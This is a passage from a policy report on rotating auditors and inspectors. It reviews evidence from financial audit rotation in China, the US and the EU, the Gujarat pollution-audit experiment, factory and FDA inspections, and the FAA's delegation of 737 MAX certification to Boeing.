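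Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011 and also found that audit quality rose in the three years after a forced change of partner. The gain was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms, and changing the partner did not help where legal institutions were more developed.

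Outside pressure on auditors may explain much of the difference between the Chinese and American findings. American auditors face lawsuits, PCAOB inspections and investors who study the accounts, so even a partner who is friendly with the client has good reasons to be careful. Where those pressures are weak, the partner's relationship with the client probably matters more, and ending it probably has a larger effect. But the two countries' studies also used different measures, and nobody has data on American audit adjustments comparable with the Chinese records.

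Another problem with China's rule is that it lets a partner return after only two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that the old partner was more likely to return to a client that had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. Partners who returned also tended to treat their former clients more favourably. Some clients may therefore have been waiting for the strict replacement to leave. In the repeated game described earlier, rotation is supposed to end the expectation of future dealings, but a short time-out preserves it. The American time-out of five years protects against this better than the EU's three.

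### Who pays for the newcomer's learning

A new partner needs time to learn how a client works. Gipper and colleagues found that total audit hours rose after a change of partner and then fell steadily through the five years. The lead partner's own hours followed the same pattern, and the partners with the least experience spent the most extra time in the first year. The median lead partner spent 293 hours a year on one client, out of roughly 6,500 for the whole team.

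Despite the extra work, fees fell in the first year after a change of partner and recovered later. A company can use the change to renegotiate, and a new partner is in a weak position to ask for more. The first-year drop was more than twice as large where local audit firms competed strongly. The audit firms therefore bore most of the cost at first. Since they put in more hours for less money and quality held up, they seem to have thought the risk from a change of partner was worth spending money to reduce.

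At larger clients, total partner hours rose in the outgoing partner's last year while the lead partner's own hours fell, most likely because the successor was already shadowing the outgoing partner and doing some of the work. Accounts from within the industry suggest that preparations can begin up to two years ahead. The new lead partner's hours at these clients did not jump in the first official year. The Federal Reserve's inspector general suggested job shadowing after the JPMorgan losses, and these changes in partner hours are the best available evidence that it makes handovers easier.

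Shadowing also complicates the research, because a successor who has spent a year beside the old partner, using the same files and much the same team, does not bring a very fresh perspective. Shadowing prevents mistakes that a newcomer would make, but it may also keep the successor from finding some problems that a newcomer would notice.

### When the whole firm changes

A new audit firm has no old judgements to defend, so it should bring a fresher view than a new partner would, but it also knows less about the client. In the American data, Gipper and colleagues observed 431 voluntary changes of audit firm. The new firms charged much less than their predecessors in the first year and worked many more hours, although they recovered most of the difference over the next five years. They were also more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's internal controls, and PCAOB inspectors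 were more likely to find faults in their first audit.

The reported weaknesses may partly reflect a fresh look, and the inspectors' findings may partly reflect the new auditor's ignorance of the company. But a company in trouble is more likely to change its auditor, and its controls may have been getting worse anyway. When the lead and review partners left the same client together, the effects were similar but much smaller. The company was also more likely to announce a restatement in the new pair's first year, perhaps because neither partner who had approved the old accounts was still in charge.

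Better evidence comes from countries that make companies change audit firms. South Korea did so for a time, and a 2010 study by Kwon, Lim and Simnett, cited by Gipper and colleagues, found start-up costs and signs that new firms underpriced their first audits to win clients. A firm that has discounted heavily may be tempted to cut back on the extra hours it needs to learn the company.

The European evidence conflicts on whether changing the audit firm or the partner brings a fresh look. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) studied key audit matters, the issues that auditors must describe in their published reports as the most important in the audit. Changing the firm brought new matters to light, while changing the partner had little effect, and forced and voluntary changes had similar effects. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory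 Auditor Rotation Rule*, which examined a system that rotates both, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Earnings looked more reliable after a change of partner, and any benefit of the dual rule probably came from partner rotation. But the study could not rule out that partner rotation worked only because firm rotation was also in force.

The two studies measured different things. A list of key audit matters shows where auditors looked, and a new firm with its own methods will look in different places without necessarily finding more errors. Earnings measures are less direct but come closer to the result investors care about. So while Federsel's finding is good evidence that a new firm thinks differently, it is only weak evidence that its audits are better.

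Limiting both the firm's and the partner's tenure can also cause harm that neither limit would cause alone. In Italy a firm may stay for nine years and a partner for seven. If the first partner serves all seven, the second has only two before the firm must leave. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, compared partners who had long and short periods left with a client. According to EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, a summary by a university project on EU policy, partners with less time left delivered lower audit quality. A partner who will leave soon gains little from learning the client's business in depth, and inherits only part of the predecessor's unwritten knowledge.

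Selection is less of a problem here than usual because the law, rather than the client, creates the short period. But the audit firm still decides how to divide the nine years and whom to send for the last two, and it might well send its least promising partner. The finding is still plausible, and it is easy to apply. The EU's standard limits of ten years for a firm and seven for a partner can leave a second partner with only three years. If the partner limit were five years, two partners could each serve a full period before the firm had to leave.

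Evidence on the EU reform as a whole is weaker. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarises a 2026 study by Mnif and Bouassida, which found that discretionary accruals at European listed companies fell after the reform. The reform also restricted the consulting work auditors could sell to their clients, strengthened audit committees and lengthened auditors' reports, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of rotation. The study also linked longer tenure to better audits. EUTRUST treats this as evidence against rotation, but if good companies tend to keep their auditors, the same correlation would appear even if longer tenure did not improve audits.

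A comparison with companies outside the rules would be more convincing. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, a 2026 seminar paper, treats the EU reform as an experiment that allows such a comparison, because firm rotation did not apply to all companies. It examines whether a few large firms gained or lost market share. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* found that the reform had not increased competition as intended between 2016 and 2020, and that the four largest firms kept a high share. The study did find greater independence, and members of audit committees credited rotation with better audits. Their opinion is informed, but they also choose the auditors, so they are likely to think well of the new ones.

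### Which limits the evidence supports

The case for changing the lead partner every five years or so is reasonably good. In the United States, the change adds some hours of work and does little measurable harm, mainly because the firm, most of the team and the files stay in place. In China, it seems to have improved audits. Researchers don't yet know whether the American limit prevents a decline in quality, because the data include no partners who stayed for eight or ten years. Steady quality over five years would be consistent with either an effective limit or an unnecessary one. Some EU countries let partners serve seven years, so researchers could compare the same partners' sixth and seventh years with their fifth. An American regulator could learn more by extending the limit to seven years for a random selection of audits.

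The argument for compulsory firm rotation is stronger than the one for partner rotation, because changing the firm limits the future fees that make an auditor reluctant to offend the client. But its drawbacks are much clearer than its benefits. A country with weak courts and little inspection of auditors might reasonably try it. Where courts and inspection are strong, the present evidence supports trying regular tenders and overlapping changes of partner first. A new firm would still depend on the client for its fee and would want to keep the client for a long time.

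## Pollution and factory auditors: who chooses and pays the inspector

A company that has to change its audit firm still chooses and pays the new one. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a bigger change, in which factories could neither choose nor pay the auditors who measured their pollution. False reports fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. Two other studies tested whether inspectors get worse at the job when they keep returning to the same site, which the Gujarat experiment did not. One covered factories that supply large retailers and brands, and the other covered plants that make medical devices.

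### The old system in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat took the state to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring independent pollution audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a research funder that supported the later experiment. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm sent a team for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke. The team then reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulated about 20,000 plants.

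The formal rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could lose the certificate for a false report. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a much tighter limit than the EU's ten years for financial auditors. But plants chose each new auditor themselves, so a firm with a reputation for leniency could easily replace a client it lost because of the limit.

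Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the business said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 rupees.

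Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings also fell just below the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants between 112.5 and 150, and only 7% above the limit. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, they found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

Readings can cluster just below a limit without fraud if plants clean their smoke only as much as the law requires. The engineers would then have found the same cluster, but they did not. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors apparently wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring anything, even where the true reading would have pleased the client. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

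### How the experiment worked

Duflo and colleagues ran the experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants they found in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to audits by private firms. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

Plants in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew their readings could be checked but not when.

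In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, judged by how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

By the end of the second year, auditors falsely reported about 5% of readings as legal in the new system, compared with 29% in the old one. Some cheating continued. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particles, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

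Duflo and colleagues found that several audit firms working under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely the readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. Nearly all the measurable improvement was in water, and the average difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference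 shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

The share of pollution readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above the limits and often remained above them. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 50% over the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to change, even when its audit was honest. The reform also did not get more plants to file audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants in the new system failed to file one.

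### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and the researchers doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the readings. Random assignment would do little if the fee was too low to pay for measurements. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks.

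Two findings give some evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution under it fell during the first year but jumped just when the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing and something else may have changed that season. Late in the second year, they repeated some readings at plants in the old system without warning the auditors. Audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at these plants too, presumably because they realised that someone might check.

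The experiment is weak evidence about rotation itself. The researchers assigned auditors afresh each year, so the new system also broke up old relationships, and the effect of doing so can't be separated from the effects of the other changes. But plants in the old system were already subject to a three-year limit, and their auditors still misreported. Where a company chooses and pays its inspector, limiting the inspector's tour is clearly not enough. In the repeated game described earlier, rotation makes the same two parties less likely to meet again, but in Gujarat the plant could reward leniency immediately through the fee for that year's audit.

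### What became of the reform

The regulator's leaders approved a permanent version in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can decide who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed fee.

J-PAL's case study describes this as expanding the tested reforms across the state, but 3ie reports that by 2019 the regulator had still not begun repeating auditors' measurements on site. Officials checked the auditors' reports instead. A former official said that the regulator had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the cause was a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of the existing auditors. The changes the regulator approved also did not include bonuses for accuracy. Because the statewide system lacks repeat measurements,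 the part of the reforms most likely to expose a false reading, we cannot assume that the 80% fall in false reports applies to it.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the Gujarat scheme but did not adopt it. Neither had a corps of pollution auditors or a court order behind it. Random assignment has since become national policy. India's government issued its Environment Audit Rules in August 2025, and Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) lists random assignment of registered auditors among the main features. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique, warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the audits partly as a way to curb illegal mining,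 according to ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). The system is still new, and in December 2026 India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* (2026) explained to businesses how to prepare for it.

In Surat, members of the research team have since worked with instruments that send the regulator live readings from factory chimneys. J-PAL reports that factories in a trial emissions market there polluted 20 to 30% less than factories under the ordinary rules. Both groups were already installing the instruments, so the difference reflects the market rather than automatic measurement. The instruments could still do much of an auditor's work, though someone has to check that factories have not tampered with them.

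### When the same inspector comes back

Large retailers and brands hire private auditors to check their suppliers' factories for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and locked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

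Factories tend to improve between audits, so a returning auditor would find fewer violations even without leniency. The researchers therefore compared each factory with itself and accounted for whether an audit was its second, third or later one. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that returning auditors went to factories that were improving faster.

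Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, or about 0.3 fewer per audit. The difference is small, and it fell to about 3% and lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded factories' first audits, which cannot include a returning auditor.

General experience had the opposite effect. Teams recorded about 6.1 violations when their longest-serving member had two years at the company and 6.7 when that member had six, after which the number levelled off. Each additional training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations. A graduate degree made no clear difference, so practical training seems to matter more than general education.

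Who paid for the audit mattered more than familiarity. Short and colleagues found that auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did. This agrees with the results from Gujarat and is a reason for concern about AI companies that pay their own outside evaluators. The team's make-up had an effect of similar size, with all-female teams recording about 6% more violations than all-male ones.

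Violation counts are ambiguous because fewer violations can mean a lenient auditor or a safer factory. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, avoided this problem by counting product recalls that followed US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants. Ball described a recall as "hard to manipulate" in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*.

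The researchers estimated how the risk of a recall at any given time depended on the last inspection, the investigator's history and the plant's own record. Compared with the risk after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. A plant with a 10% risk of a recall in some period after the first visit would have a risk of about 12% after the second and nearly 16% after the third. The estimate for the third visit is the least certain, because only 285 of the inspections were an investigator's third or later visit.

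Inspection results, both good and bad, also predicted recalls less reliably when the investigator had inspected the plant before. Returning investigators were not noticeably less likely to give the most serious result, so any harm from familiarity probably didn't come from an obvious reluctance to punish. Siemsen suggested that plants relax their standards once they know the investigator, while Shah, in Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), suggested that investigators become complacent.

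The FDA might also have sent the same investigator back to plants it was already worried about, which would produce the same pattern without any complacency. The researchers found no link between an investigator's earlier visits to a plant and the plant's recent recalls or last inspection result. This makes the explanation less likely, though FDA managers may have known things that are not in the data.

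### Keeping the expertise and changing the site

These studies support treating general expertise, such as knowing how factories falsify payroll records, differently from knowledge of one firm, which usually comes with familiarity. An agency can let inspectors spend a whole career in one industry while limiting their time at any one firm. The evidence from supply-chain audits suggests that the best person to send is a well-trained auditor with several years' experience who has never been to that factory.

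The evidence that general expertise helps is mixed, however. Ball and colleagues found that an investigator's experience at other plants had no clear effect on the risk of recalls. This may be because their investigators averaged about 23 inspections elsewhere. If most learning happens early, as the levelling-off in the factory audits suggests, many would already have learned most of what they could from such experience.

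A more serious objection is that some knowledge is specific to a site, and a newcomer won't have it. One examiner needed 18 months to understand JPMorgan, and at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant only someone who had been there for a while could have remembered how seldom the filters used to clog. The audits in these studies depend much less on such knowledge. Any qualified engineer can measure a chimney's emissions correctly, which is also why the Gujarat researchers could check the auditors so cheaply. Factory auditors work through a standard list of possible violations, such as a blocked exit. Nobody can repeat a bank examiner's judgement of managers in the same way.

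The studies also cover only the beginning of a relationship. Most of the FDA inspections were an investigator's first visit to the plant, and very few were the fourth or later. An investigator on a third visit may already be on friendly terms with the managers but still know far less about the plant than a resident inspector does after two years. The harm from familiarity could appear before the benefit of deep knowledge, and these results would then exaggerate the case for rotating inspectors quickly. Duflo and colleagues similarly concede that financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, may need assignments longer than a year.

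The best test of the objection is in the online appendix to the FDA study. In 73% of the 1,570 repeat visits, the investigator had also made the previous inspection. In the other 27%, the investigator had been to the plant before, but a colleague had made the previous inspection. Experience from back-to-back visits was associated with a recall risk about 20% higher per visit, while experience from returning after a colleague's inspection was associated with a risk about 40% lower. If site knowledge were useless, returning investigators should have done no better than newcomers, so the result suggests that knowing a plant helps, provided someone else inspects it in between. The result needs to be replicated, because it rests on only 423 visits and the FDA did not choose at random who went back.

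Two inspectors could do this by taking turns at two plants, so that each knows both plants but neither inspects the same one twice in a row. An inspector who ignored a fault as a favour would have to expect the other to find it at the next inspection. In China, company audit partners who returned after a two-year break tended to favour their old clients, but the client was paying their firm and could press for the return of a partner it liked. Taking turns is therefore safer where the agency pays the inspectors and fixes the order in advance. It would take more staff time at a large bank or a nuclear plant, because two people would each have to spend a year or more learning each site.

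## Boeing and the FAA: an overseer that relied on the company's engineers

Limiting how long inspectors stay is of little use if they never knew enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, let Boeing employees approve most of the 737 MAX airliner. FAA staff did not properly understand a new piece of the plane's flight-control software, which played a critical part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, but by July 2026 Boeing had regained the power to certify its newly built planes as safe to fly, which it had lost after the crashes.

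### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve an airliner's design and an airworthiness certificate to confirm that an individual plane is safe to fly when it leaves the factory. The law lets the agency delegate work on both to qualified people outside government. The agency has done so for more than 50 years because its staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. It delegated more as aircraft grew more complex, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation.

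Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many worked for manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, which delegates authority to the company. Boeing could then choose which of its employees would act for the FAA, and it paid and supervised them. It had about 1,500 of these delegates during the MAX's certification.

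To get a design approved, the company submits plans listing the applicable safety rules and explaining how it will show that the design meets them. The FAA decides which items to check itself and which to delegate. Boeing's designers then carry out the tests and analyses, and either a delegate or an FAA engineer judges whether the results meet the rules. The FAA then reviews the delegates' work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the certificate. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

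The FAA is supposed to handle anything new or critical to safety itself and delegate routine work. To do that, it has to recognise what is new, and with the MAX it depended on Boeing to tell it.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX was an update of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to show only that the changed parts, and the parts they affected, met the rules. The main change was larger engines in a different position. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that this change led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at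 a time.

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight testing, the company extended the software to low speeds, where the plane behaved unacceptably when close to a stall, and made MCAS much more aggressive. Boeing did not update its certification plans or some of its safety documents to describe these changes, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned this review from a team drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

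Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, but the information was scattered among many documents and among groups that had little contact with one another. The reviewers concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from Boeing's submissions which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing submitted its analysis of what could go wrong only in summary and too late to affect the design, and important assumptions stayed in its internal papers. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the system either.

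One of these assumptions was that a pilot would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot could easily overcome. Boeing took the four seconds from FAA guidance written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no research supporting the figure. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and no rule required it to.

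Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA's own staff at first handled the safety documents about MCAS, but the agency later delegated those too.

Judging in hindsight, the reviewers believed that direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Their reason was that MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not foreseen, and an FAA engineer who knew this would probably have demanded a formal analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

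On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same plane had landed safely the night before with the same fault, because a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 another false reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

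A 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

### Too few engineers to check the work

In 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The inspector general later counted 42 employees and 23 engineers. On either count, Boeing's delegates outnumbered the office's staff by more than 30 to one, though this ratio exaggerates the problem because the office was supposed to supervise the delegates, not repeat their work. It is more worrying that the office had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, and some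 of them were new engineers with little certification experience.

A shortage of expertise on this scale tends to get worse, because an office without enough engineers has to delegate more, and its engineers then get less practice and learn less about each new design. The reviewers thought FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved in it. Such engineers are also less able to tell which tasks the agency should have kept, so they rely on the company to identify the risks. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a label that would have drawn closer scrutiny. Any overseer that lets firms decide which risks deserve attention could have the same problem, including one that relies on AI companies' testing of their own models.

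This kind of dependence can arise even if no one at the agency likes the firm or wants a job there, and rotation would make it worse. If only two people follow an aircraft program, moving one of them removes about half of what the agency knows about it. The FAA needed more experienced engineers and needed to give them enough of the work to keep their skills up.

The delegates could have made up for some of what the FAA lacked, since they understood the plane and acted on the agency's behalf. But Boeing's procedures told them to try to resolve any difficulty internally first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify one of the agency's documented methods, and had to give the company a summary of the conversation afterwards. In 2016 one delegate raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, the two problems that later brought down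 both planes. According to the House committee, colleagues dismissed some of the concerns or did not look into them thoroughly, and the delegate, who was not required to report them to the FAA, did not do so.

The 2005 reform had put Boeing managers between the delegates and the FAA, partly so that FAA experts would get fewer questions. This saved the FAA time, but the questions had also been an easy way for its staff to learn what worried the people closest to the design.

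### Pressure on engineers and deference by managers

In a survey Boeing ran in November 2016, 39% of the delegates reported "undue pressure". A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The results are fairly strong evidence because Boeing collected them itself, two years before the first crash.

The FAA's own survey of its safety staff is harder to interpret. Among respondents in the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But only a quarter of the 7,147 people invited took part, and the survey took place after the crashes, when discontented staff may have been more willing to respond. And 69% of respondents said they were comfortable reporting safety problems.

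Some decisions went Boeing's way even though the FAA had the expertise to judge them. FAA specialists objected to how Boeing protected the rudder cables on the MAX and guarded against lightning on the 787, another Boeing airliner. The House committee found that senior FAA managers overruled the specialists and sided with Boeing in both cases. Hiring more engineers would not have changed either outcome.

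The FAA failed on MCAS mainly because it did not know enough about the system, and Boeing was partly responsible for that. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system to avoid stricter certification and additional pilot training. A delegate who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

The House committee called the FAA's oversight of Boeing a case of regulatory capture. The cases in which FAA managers overruled specialists fit Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture better than MCAS does, because the managers acted at Boeing's request. But managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule a specialist, and the committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, were looking for failures rather than examining a representative sample of decisions.

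Before letting the MAX fly again, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests. By then the FAA knew how dangerous a slow reaction could be, so ignorance is a poor explanation for letting Boeing influence them.

### The case for delegation

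Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not advise the FAA to stop delegating. Its members described delegates as a pool of expertise and thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. To do all the work itself, the FAA would need many more engineers, in specialties where most of the experienced people already work for manufacturers. It would also have to keep them busy between major projects, which can be years apart for a single model.

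Supporters can also point to an excellent safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in an accident. The FAA calculated that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% over two decades. The agency delegated work throughout that time, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

The record is weaker support for delegating to companies, because most of the airliners in service during those years had designs that predated the 2005 reform. Boeing developed the 787 under the new system, and regulators grounded it early in its service after two battery failures. That was in 2013, four years before the FAA approved the MAX. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed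 the omission.

### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency also approves each employee a large manufacturer chooses as a delegate. Delegates may speak to FAA staff directly, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with their work.

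These provisions deal with most of what went wrong with MCAS. The disclosure rule is probably the most valuable, because it gives FAA engineers the information they need to decide what to keep. But Boeing still pays the delegates, and disclosure only helps if someone at the agency has the time and skill to understand what the company submits.

The FAA seems to be keeping more of the important work. When it approved the smallest MAX model, the MAX-7, in August 2026, it said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' reactions (FAA, 2026). It also required changes to the flight-control software and the cockpit warnings. The review took almost a decade. The FAA approved the largest model, the 737-10, in October (Holloway, 2026). It has not said how many tasks it delegated on the MAX-7, so nobody can compare its role with the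 original MAX, where it kept 12 of 91 tasks.

### The door plug and Boeing's return to self-certification

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The mistake was made in the factory, so better certification of the design would not have prevented it.

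The FAA, not Boeing's delegates, had issued this plane's airworthiness certificate, as it had for every MAX since 2019, and its inspectors missed the fault. Bolts behind a cabin wall are hard to see on a finished plane, and someone watching the assembly would have had a much better chance of noticing the fault. Taking over the final check made that check more independent of Boeing, but the FAA had not learned much more about how Boeing built its planes.

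The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 planes a month. It later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations around that time, including the blowout, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. A production limit should worry a manufacturer far more than a fine of that size. In 2024, though, the limit had little effect because investigations and a strike kept output well below it.

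Boeing has since regained the right to issue airworthiness certificates for finished planes. It had lost this right for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the second time because of production faults. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some of these planes, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. On 20 July 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all of them again, after eight months in which both had reported similar production quality. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the production limit also rose, to 42 planes a month and then to 47.

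The FAA says the change frees its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production. This is a good argument, given the missing bolts, provided the inspectors do move to the assembly line and the agency does not cut their posts. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, denied softening the rules but said he wanted "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process", in an interview quoted in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026). Given how FAA managers treated their specialists before the crashes, the agency should at least record who makes each disputed decision and why.

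Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the two sets of inspectors, but Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was watching the results. Similar findings also don't rule out faults that both sides missed. Now that Boeing issues all the certificates, the FAA could reinspect a random sample of planes without warning, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' measurements. It could do some of these inspections before the cabin walls go in. The FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years from June 2025, so it has until mid-2028 to collect the results before deciding whether to renew it again.

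## Examiners and lawyers who go to work for the firms they oversaw

Manufacturers employ most of the experienced aircraft engineers in the United States, so the FAA has to compete with them for staff. Bank and securities regulators also compete with the industries they oversee, and lose many people to better-paid jobs there. The hope of such a job may make officials lenient toward a future employer, or it may make them work harder to show their ability. Researchers have found the extra effort among SEC lawyers and the leniency mainly among patent examiners.

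### Two rival predictions

A law firm might hire a former official for their influence over old colleagues or for their superior knowledge of the rules. An official who hopes for such a job has reason to avoid making enemies if firms want influence, but to take on hard cases and win them if firms want expertise. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call these the "rent-seeking" and "human capital" hypotheses.

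Officials who are tough in order to advance their careers can also do harm. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, point out that officials might favour needlessly complex rules, because banks will pay more for someone who understands them.

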